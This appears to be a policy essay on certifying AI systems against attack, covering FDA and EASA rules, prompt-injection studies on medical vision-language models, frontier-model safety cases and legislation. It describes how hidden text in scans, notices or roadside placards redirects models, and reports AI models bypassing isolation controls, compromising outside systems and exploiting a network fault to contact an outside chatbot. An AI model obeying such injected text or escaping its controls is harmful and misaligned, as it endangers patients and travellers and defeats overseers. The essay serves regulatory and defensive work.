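Training sets for these models are so large that even their developers typically can't know everything in them, according to FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for the agency's advisory committee on digital health. A device maker may also be unable to get details of the architecture or training. This makes data poisoning hard to rule out. The maker of the stroke detector can record who supplied and labelled each scan, but it can't do that for the training set of another company's model.

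The model may also do things outside the product's intended use, which FDA relies on to decide how strictly to regulate the product. FDA gives the example of software that summarises a conversation between doctor and patient and adds a diagnosis neither of them mentioned.

Models that can interpret text are open to a new kind of evasion attack called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model processes. The attacker doesn't need gradients or a copy of the model. A bound on pixel changes also describes the attack poorly, because a short sentence in the corner of a scan may change a few pixels a great deal. The stroke detector would not follow such instructions because it does not process language.

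Finally, the supplier can change the model after the applicant has tested it. Suppliers may control when the model refuses a request and which version runs, as the law firm Hall Render notes in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). An update could therefore make a device easier to attack. Under FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software, the device maker remains responsible for safety even though it has given up control of the software's life cycle.

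### EASA's rules for models somebody else trained

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper sets three objectives for reused models. Under RU-01, the applicant assesses the impact of reuse before building the model into a component. This means comparing the model's intended behaviour, ODD and performance with the new application's requirements, and checking the documentation, the licence and the required development level. Under RU-02, the applicant analyses the functions of an off-the-shelf model to confirm that they suit the component. Under RU-03, the applicant identifies the functions it will not use and prepares to deactivate them.

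The number of robustness objectives that still apply depends on how the applicant obtained the model. EASA distinguishes between off-the-shelf models that the applicant must convert for its own hardware and those supplied as ready-to-run software already verified on a particular computer. It deals separately with fine-tuning, in which the applicant trains an existing model further on its own data.

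| Objective | Fine-tuned by the applicant | Bought, then converted | Bought ready to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-02, which includes setting robustness levels | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| LM-11, stability of the learning algorithm | Applies | Supplier's documents may suffice | Supplier's documents may suffice |
| LM-13, robustness of the trained model, including adversarial cases | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
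| IMP-10, robustness of the installed model | Applies | Applies | Applies |

The last column omits LM-13, the only robustness objective that mentions adversarial cases and the one the security objectives rely on for evasion tests. An applicant that buys a ready-to-run model could therefore argue that no robustness objective specifically requires an attack test, even though the applicant probably knows less about this model than about one it trained. EASA should apply LM-13 to these models too.

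If the supplier's documents are insufficient for objective LM-11, EASA expects the applicant to meet the objective itself, for instance by retraining the model with altered data and comparing the results. An avionics company could do this for a model that detects runways, but hardly for a large language model, because it lacks the training data and the money. In practice, the supplier would have to cooperate.

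### Switching off what a language model does not need

RU-03 makes sense for a detector that has separate outputs for runways, vehicles and birds. Engineers who need only the runway output can delete the other two and test that they are gone.

A hypothetical cockpit aid uses a language model to read notices to pilots and report whether a runway is closed. The same model might also translate, write software and give medical advice. Nobody has a complete list of its functions, so the applicant cannot finish the analysis under RU-02. The functions also share the same parameters, so none of them is a separate part that the applicant could remove.

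The applicant could instruct the model to discuss only runways, but an attacker's text reaches the model through the same channel as the instruction and may override it. Fine-tuning the model to refuse other requests would make unwanted answers rarer, but an attacker could still search for a prompt that produces one.

A better method is to restrict the model's output. A model that writes 100 word fragments, each chosen from 100,000, has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies, but conventional software around it could accept only "open", "closed" or "unclear" and treat anything else as "unclear". The aid then cannot give medical advice, whatever the prompt, and engineers can verify the surrounding software in the usual way. They can also remove any connection that would let the model send messages or change the flight plan.

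This is as close to deactivation as a language model is likely to get, and an authority could reasonably accept it for RU-03. However, a sentence planted in a notice could still change "closed" to "open". Prompt injection exploits the model's ability to follow instructions, and an applicant that relies on this ability can't switch it off. The remaining three answers still need attack tests.

EASA has not yet said how it would judge such an aid. Issue 02 leaves language models to a later issue. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and said the draft completed the technical scope of its AI roadmap, but its announcement does not mention language models. Research continues, and Ryan reports that EASA's AI conference in September included a session on it. FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that helps crews compare options, was one of ten finalists in a competition there. Its maker says the pilot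 still makes the decisions and can trace the software's reasoning.

### Instructions hidden in medical images

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) measured how well prompt injection works. They asked four models to describe images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT and MRI scans, tissue slides and skin photographs. In 594 attacks, they added an instruction to ignore the lesion, either in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in the image shown before it. Some of the writing was too faint or small for a person to notice easily.

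*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with 100 video clips and eight tasks, such as detecting bleeding, polyps or a forgotten sponge. The table gives the share of correct answers in both studies. The video figures are for misleading text that stayed on screen throughout the clip.

| Task | Model | No attack | Hidden or misleading text |
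|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours | Claude 3 Opus | 65% | 30% |
| Finding tumours | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 43% |
| Finding tumours | GPT-4o | 78% | 11% |
| Finding tumours | Reka Core | 59% | 8% |
| Judging surgical video | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 22% |
| Judging surgical video | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 50% |
| Judging surgical video | o4-mini-high | 65% | 24% |
| Judging surgical video | Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 16% |

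These general-purpose models were not approved as medical devices, and several missed so many tumours without any attack that no hospital should have relied on them. The sample of eighteen patients was also small, and developers have since released newer models. The rates are therefore a poor guide to any product on sale. Certifiers should worry more about how little skill the attack takes. Anyone who can edit an image before it reaches the model can add a sentence to it. Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals often receive scans from outside radiologists on unprotected discs, and that a malicious browser extension could alter a prompt on its way to the model. Digital signatures can protect the scans, but many other documents a language model reads are unsigned.

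The defences mostly failed. Clusmann and colleagues asked a second copy of the model to look for malicious content and correct the first answer. This did not help for three of the four models, because the second copy was not an independent backup and had the same weakness. Telling the model to behave ethically reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but did not work for the other models.

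Asking a model to explain its reasoning is not a reliable defence. Zhang and colleagues had the models assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before deciding whether a patient was bleeding. False text on the screen made these assessments less accurate too. With this extra step, accuracy under attack rose from 42% to 67% for Qwen 2.5-VL but fell from 50% to 37% for o4-mini-high, though each figure is based on only ten clips. A pilot or surgeon who checks a model's reasoning might therefore find a consistent explanation for a wrong answer.

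### What FDA's advisers asked for

The FDA's digital health committee discussed generative AI in November 2024 and again a year later. At the first meeting, a Deloitte consultant warned that poorly written prompts could accidentally take a product outside its intended use, and suggested rules to prevent this, as McCarty (2024) reports in *Hazards of prompt engineering a concern for regulation of GenAI*.

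The second meeting concerned a hypothetical prescription app that uses a language model to treat depression in adults. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), members wanted trials with a stronger comparison than a waiting list, and evidence on patients' daily functioning and how often the app misses signs of danger. After sale, they wanted the manufacturer to monitor for overuse, harm and changes in performance. They asked for much stronger evidence for an app that diagnoses people without a clinician, and for one that treats children.

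FDA's summaries of the discussion do not include deliberate attacks among the risks. This is understandable for a therapy app, whose most likely "attacker" is a distressed patient who keeps pushing for a harmful answer without thinking of it as an attack. One speaker described sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, which makes such pressure more likely to succeed. Two speakers from MIT urged FDA to require access for independent researchers, who could then test models with simulated patients in crisis. The same access would let them test for prompt injection.

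### The UpDoc clearance

The FDA cleared UpDoc, a prescription app for insulin management, through the 510(k) process on 23 December 2025, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). UpDoc's developer announced the clearance six months later and described the app as the first cleared medical software with a patient-facing language model. But MedTech Dive wrote in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, perhaps because UpDoc was only starting to be deployed.

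The claim to be first is hard to check because outsiders depend largely on company announcements and on summaries that may not mention a device's foundation model. FDA has said it will explore ways to tag devices that contain such models, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*.

Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that patients talk to UpDoc's language model, but a fixed algorithm calculates their insulin dose under a plan from their doctor. It adds that FDA put the app in the same category as drug dose calculators. The design resembles a safety cage because an attacker who took over the conversation could not rewrite the dosing rule.

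The conversation can still affect the dose because it also logs blood glucose, meals and symptoms, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*. If the model recorded a glucose reading of 110 as 310, the algorithm would calculate the dose from the wrong number. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by asking the patient to confirm the recorded value. Displaying the dose directly from the algorithm also prevents the language model from changing it.

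### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that mentions prompt injection. On its web page for the paper, FDA stresses that the paper is not guidance and does not set out what evidence FDA expects in submissions.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the approach, which is modelled on how medicine assesses doctors. A device would first be tested on a broad set of benchmarks, then in more realistic clinical conditions. One of the ten proposed test areas is whether the device stays within its scope despite adversarial prompts, prompt injection, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift. Refusing too many legitimate requests would also count against it. A separate area covers natural disturbances such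 as rephrased questions. The tests would apply to the finished device, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.

This is much more specific than the fuzz test and penetration test in FDA's 2025 draft. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA does not say how much scrutiny it would apply at each level of risk, so the number of attacks a device must withstand remains open. FDA is also considering shared benchmarks, which would make devices easier to compare. However, a fixed list of malicious prompts soon measures only resistance to old attacks, so testers should also write new prompts for each device.

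FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells services to device makers, strongly favours this and suggests rerunning tests every night to catch unannounced changes by the supplier. Nightly testing could work well. For example, if 1% of attacks normally succeed, a manufacturer could try 200 fresh ones each night and investigate whenever seven or more succeed. It would get a false alarm about once every eight months. If an update raised the success rate to 5%, the manufacturer would have an 88% chance of noticing on the first night.

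FDA is considering several ways to control such updates, from internal records to advance approval, with change control plans as one option, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency also proposes a voluntary file in which the supplier would confidentially describe its model to FDA, including the training data, safeguards and any commitment to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. The file would help a reviewer judge the risk of poisoning, but suppliers have little incentive to take part, and the device maker might still not see the contents.

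Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for these devices because developers are best able to evaluate them. The groups are right that a hospital can't realistically test a language model against attack. But "developer" covers both the model's supplier and the device maker, and a thorough attack test requires the supplier's knowledge of how the model was trained as well as the device maker's knowledge of the instructions and limits around it.

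### Driving systems that can read

Vehicle authorities have said little publicly about driving systems built on vision-language models. Japan's proposal to examine end-to-end systems came closest to addressing them. A vision-language model that drives the car would raise the same concerns as other end-to-end systems, and it could also read text in its surroundings.

A driverless taxi that can read could interpret a temporary sign telling drivers to use the left lane, even if its training data contained no such sign. It might also follow a placard that a bystander holds up. Reading is too useful for the company to simply disable, so the taxi has to determine which text has authority over it. People make that judgement partly from context, such as whether a sign stands beside roadworks.

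UN Regulation 155 applies even less clearly to this attack than to stickers on a stop sign, because the attacker alters nothing. The new UN rules for automated driving are more helpful because their benchmark is a competent and careful driver. Such a driver would ignore a handwritten order to drive through a red light, so a taxi that obeyed it would not meet the benchmark. An authority could test this on a closed track with a few placards, changing the wording between runs so that the manufacturer can't prepare for particular sentences.

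## Applying certification practice to general-purpose models

The developers of the stroke detector, the taxi and the runway finder can each tell a certifier what the product is for. A company that releases a large language model leaves its customers to decide much of that, and they may use it to summarise letters, write software or plan experiments. No law in the United States or the European Union requires an authority to approve such a model before release, though members of Congress have proposed one. Whoever takes on that job could borrow existing certifiers' practices, but several of them depend on conditions that a general-purpose model does not meet.

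### No correct answer, no boundary and no target

An attack test on the stroke detector needs a correct answer y for each scan. Most requests to a language model have many acceptable answers, and reviewers may disagree about whether a given reply is a failure at all. A tester can get round this by listing outcomes that should never occur, such as working instructions for a biological weapon, or an email that sends a user's files to a stranger. If B is that list, the attacker looks for any input x such that

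f(x) ∈ B,

which means that the model's output f(x) is on the list. This gives the tester something definite to count, but a model that passes could still fail in ways that nobody listed.

For a language model, the formula also has no bound e. Someone attacking the stroke detector has to keep the scan looking like a scan, but a person can type anything into a language model. Engineers also cannot divide the possible texts into intervals and cover them with tests, because texts do not vary along a few physical scales such as visibility or distance.

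Certifiers would also lack a target failure rate. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers use that figure to work out how reliable each component must be. Developers of general-purpose models have defined how severe an event must be to count, but not how rare it must be. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage in one incident.

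Suppose a government decided to accept one such incident per century from a particular model. Suppose also that 1,000 people a year seriously ask the model for help with an attack, that it helps a fraction r of them, and that each person it helps has a probability p of causing a disaster. The limit is then

1,000 × r × p ≤ 0.01 per year.

If p is 1 in 1,000, the model may help up to 1% of these people, but if p is 1 in 10, it may help only 0.01%. Nobody can measure p without a record of such disasters, so a regulator cannot derive a limit for the model as Hawkins did for missed stop signs.

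### Why a fixed test makes a poor pass mark

Attackers also change their methods once they know the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences for language models, some meant to stop users from getting harmful answers and others to stop prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the attacks were adapted to each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of them. Two defences against prompt injection let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but over 95% of the adapted ones. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks never did.

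The researchers gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. They also warn that the rates are not comparable between defences. The study is therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary criminal would succeed against a commercial service with several layers of protection, but it is strong evidence against using a pass mark such as "blocks 99% of these 1,000 prompts".

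A developer could meet that mark with a filter that recognises those 1,000 prompts and nothing else. A certifier could prevent this by keeping the prompts secret, but the result would still say little about a persistent attacker. Suppose a model withstands all 1,000 secret prompts. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate on similar prompts is below about 0.3%. If the true rate is 0.3% and an attacker tries 1,000 independent prompts of the same quality, the chance that at least one works is

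1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This takes patience and an account that nobody closes, but no special skill.

For image models, testers have PGD, an automatic attack that takes little compute and works better than anything people devise by hand. Nasr and colleagues report that automatic attacks on language models are slow and compute-intensive, and that human experts routinely do better. A certifier's result for a language model would therefore depend partly on the skill of the testers it hired.

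A more useful pass mark would be the amount of effort the model withstood. UL already rates safes this way. To earn its TL-30 rating, a safe has to resist skilled testers with hand and power tools for 30 minutes of working time. A model's certificate might state that five experts who knew exactly how the safeguards worked spent 400 hours without obtaining anything on list B. But a burglar has to repeat the work on every safe, whereas a prompt that works on one copy of a model will usually work on all of them, and anyone can post it online. The certificate would therefore also need a figure for how quickly the developer can find and block an attack after somebody publishes it.

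### Stating the use, the users and the version

The FDA judges a device against its intended use, and the developer of a driving system states its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to operate in. These limits are meaningful because the product can do little else. A stroke detector cannot write malware, but a language model may be able to, and a user who wants malware will ignore terms of use that forbid it.

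A certifier could instead limit the claim to one version of a model, on one service, with defined users and tools. A claim about a public chatbot would then not cover the same model when it processes a company's email. Developers already distinguish between users. OpenAI offers some advanced capabilities only to vetted security specialists and life scientists, through programmes called Daybreak and Rosalind, according to a Japanese account of its safeguards, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

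Such a claim would no longer hold if the developer published the model's parameters. Anyone could then train the safeguards away and run the model without a filter, and the developer could not recall it.

### Threat models that name a harm

Threat modelling is the easiest practice to transfer because it does not depend on the product having a single function. For a language model, the security team has to consider a user who wants help the model is meant to refuse, an outsider who plants instructions in a document the model reads, and a thief who tries to steal the model's parameters.

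The threat model for a general-purpose model also has to include the model itself as a possible attacker. In July 2026, during an internal security evaluation, OpenAI's models bypassed controls meant to isolate them and compromised some systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models were running with reduced safeguards and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. A runway detector can give a wrong answer, but it does not try to bypass its monitor, so the threat models for cars and aircraft do not cover a component that acts against its own controls.

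Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assess four risks from their most advanced models: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. This short list lets testers concentrate on attacks that could cause serious harm, but it leaves out smaller harms. A planted sentence that makes an insulin app record the wrong glucose value might injure one patient, far below a threshold of 50 deaths, so the model's developer may never test for it, although the app's manufacturer still has to.

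### Holding back from high-stakes use

EASA keeps learned components out of the most critical functions until it has more experience, and it can enforce this limit because it controls which designs may fly. Nobody has that kind of control over what people do with a language model, although FDA and EASA can restrict the products they approve, and developers can restrict access and tools. Tests before release help to set those restrictions, and GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes how developers use them to decide on release conditions and design safeguards.

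OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, also divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must cover both the model and its safeguards. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think training a model to behave well is enough yet to prevent harm.

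This resembles an aircraft maker's move from test flights to passenger service, but a model's risks do not grow in the same order. Once OpenAI's staff use a model in their work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, and it happens before any customer has the product. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. A regulator that copied the FDA and started at the point of sale would miss these internal uses.

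In one respect, operating experience is better evidence for language models than for aircraft, because users constantly try to defeat the safeguards of public chatbots. A year of public use is a real test of those safeguards if the developer notices when users succeed.

### Assessors who can refuse

A manufacturer takes a notified body's questions seriously because it cannot sell the device without a certificate. Outside assessors of general-purpose models usually cannot block a release, and they depend on the developer for access.

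Outside assessors are gaining better access to general-purpose models. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which study AI models, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors inside the company can examine safeguards that customers never see, but OpenAI chose them, and they have no legal power to stop a release.

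Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes the agreement as nonbinding. Auditors can also do very different work. An auditor who checks that a company followed its own procedure may never attack a model, much as an assessor under UL 4600 may check a safety case without repeating any test.

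A government assessor would have more power but might not be independent of politicians. The US centre for testing AI models, CAISI, is an independent part of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes how officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office.

An assessor would be more independent of the developer if a regulator chose it and the developer only paid the bill. The assessor should also have to publish how much time and access it had, so that readers can tell a thorough attack from a brief one. Some of the rules may come from US states. OpenAI supports two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

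### Retesting a model that changes every week

Aviation certifiers approve one exact version of a component, and the manufacturer seldom changes it. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* calls multi-year, document-based certification untenable for models that developers replace weekly or even daily.

Zhao proposes a machine-readable record for each safety claim. The record contains the property, how the developer measured it, the test conditions, the result and a cryptographic hash of the exact model. If the developer changes the model, the hash no longer matches, and software can block the release until the tests have run again. A device maker with a change control plan could also use such a record.

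The proposal works less well when a developer combines several models. In Zhao's example, one model has a robustness score of 0.8 and another 0.6, and a "conservative" score for the pair voting together is the lower figure, 0.6. But if the scores are the shares of images on which each model withstands attack, and the models fail on different images, both are right on only 40% of the images. One wrong answer may be enough to spoil a two-model vote, so a conservative score would be 0.4. Developers who combine separately tested models therefore need to test the whole product against attacks.

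Automatic retesting also leaves out human attackers, who find the most flaws. If a thorough test by experts takes six weeks and the model changes weekly, their findings are about six versions old when the test ends. A regulator could require automatic attacks on every version, with new human testing at fixed intervals and after any marked increase in the model's abilities. The EU code similarly asks developers, with some exceptions, to update the safety report on their most capable models at least every six months.

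### Incidents and indicators

Airlines report near misses as well as crashes, and investigators independent of the manufacturer find out what happened. A language model that runs as an online service could support an even better reporting system, because the developer can keep every request and reply. But the harm usually happens outside the service, so a developer may see that its model explained how to break into a server and never learn whether the user did it.

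Incidents inside the developer's own systems are easier to measure. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's models in training used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the work. Times like these would make good safety performance indicators. A regulator could set a limit for each and compare developers.

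OpenAI investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they caused harm, and any employee can propose a case for publication. If staff disagree about publishing it, an internal safety group decides. The EU code requires signatories to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. But an attack that defeats a safeguard and harms nobody may not count as serious, so a regulator that wants to learn from near misses needs a separate rule requiring companies to report them.

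A count of known attacks also omits those that nobody noticed. Two separate sources can give a rough idea of how many there are. Suppose a developer's monitors find 80 successful attacks in a month, outside researchers report 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The estimated total is

80 × 50 / 20 = 200,

of which 90 are on neither list. This assumes that the two sources find attacks independently. If some attackers are good at hiding from both, the true total is higher.

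### Safety cases for frontier models

OpenAI has begun to adapt the safety case to its most advanced models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

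A developer could argue that a model lacks the knowledge and skill to give an untrained person significant help in making a biological weapon. This argument is strong because it covers every current and future attacker, since no prompt can extract an ability that the model does not have. It requires testers who try hard to bring out everything the model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the intention to test this way among the commitments that recur in developers' safety policies. The argument no longer holds when a newer model has the ability.

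The developer then has to argue that its safeguards stop people from using the ability, and this argument depends on attack tests. A weak safeguard can look strong if the test attacks are poor, so an assessor needs a record of what the attackers knew, how long they worked and which attempts came close.

### What rules and bills require

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, which is more explicit than anything in FDA's guidance or UN Regulation 155. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. They can show compliance with these duties by following the voluntary code of practice.

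Under the code, safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure, including attempts to bypass the model's restrictions through prompts or remove them through further training. Developers must normally bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when a search finds nobody qualified. They must also protect unpublished parameters from outside attackers and their own staff. The code sets no maximum rate of successful attacks. Each developer defines its own levels of risk, decides which are acceptable, and reports to the AI Office without waiting for approval. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how one company applies its existing process to the code and to California's law on frontier AI.

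A US presidential order of June 2026 asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The review is voluntary and, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

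In practice the government appears to have more influence than that. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two unnamed people who say that officials decide which organisations may use the newest models. A White House official denied that it gives approvals. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement de facto licensing. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised its testing framework in August but kept it from the public. It had still not released the framework in mid-October.

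*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would put a federal evaluation system into law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act binding, code voluntary | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | No approval before release, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
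| OpenAI's safety reviews | Company policy | OpenAI, with outside testers for its most capable models | OpenAI |
| US testing framework | Voluntary and unpublished | Government | Nobody, formally |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations | Government |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations | Government, whose approval every advanced model would need |
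| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the aviation model, in which the authority takes part long before the product is finished. Its evaluators would test models before staff use them, and the models would have to meet government safety standards. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable, because most measures would start only after 18 months.

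### Should release depend on approval?

Supporters of approval argue that a company that has spent billions on a model and fears its competitors has a conflict of interest, so it should not be the only judge of whether the evidence is good enough. In a letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups call for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies use or release them (ARI, 2026). Delay costs money, but a developer cannot take back a model's parameters after releasing them, and nobody can undo a successful biological attack.

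They can also point out that certifiers do not wait for perfect measurements. FDA and EASA have no agreed figure for robustness against attack, yet they judge applications, ask for more evidence and restrict how people may use the product. A legal duty can also prompt the research needed to meet it. In 1962 Congress required drug makers to prove that their drugs work, but FDA did not set out in detail what counts as an adequate trial until 1970. OpenAI makes a related argument when it urges governments to agree on safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn.

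Opponents can answer that the randomised trial already existed in 1962, and that drug trials have no adversary trying to defeat them. No comparable method exists for testing a model's safeguards. An authority relying on the original papers' tests would have approved most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. Its certificate would have done harm, because customers would have trusted the defences more and monitored them less. Developers would also have trained their models to pass the official test.

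Even people who want strict rules admit that the measurements are missing. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes hazard levels like those for nuclear sites, says that AI has "no common measuring stick". OpenAI wants developers to pass shared safety checks before they build more capable models, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company leaves open both the threshold and how to pass. If the standard is vague or secret, officials can favour one company over another. Delaying a model can also cause harm, since a model that can attack software can also help defenders repair it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against relying on institutional faith in place of verifiable evidence, and the public would need that kind of faith to trust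 a certificate based on a poor test.

The opponents are right that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe, but their argument is weaker against an authority that can block a release because of a specific, demonstrated failure. If three testers get a model to produce working weapon instructions in an afternoon, anyone with access can repeat the attack and confirm that the safeguard failed, without needing a calibrated scale. An approval law could begin by granting the power to block releases on those grounds. A certificate should say only that the model withstood a specified effort by specified testers.

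A pass mark based on effort needs more preparation, and the 18 months in the SAFE AI Act would allow time for it. The new evaluators could give two separate teams the same model, list of forbidden outcomes and budget, then compare their results. If one team produced a forbidden outcome after 10 hours and the other still had not after 200, whether a model met a 100-hour pass mark would depend mostly on which team tested it.
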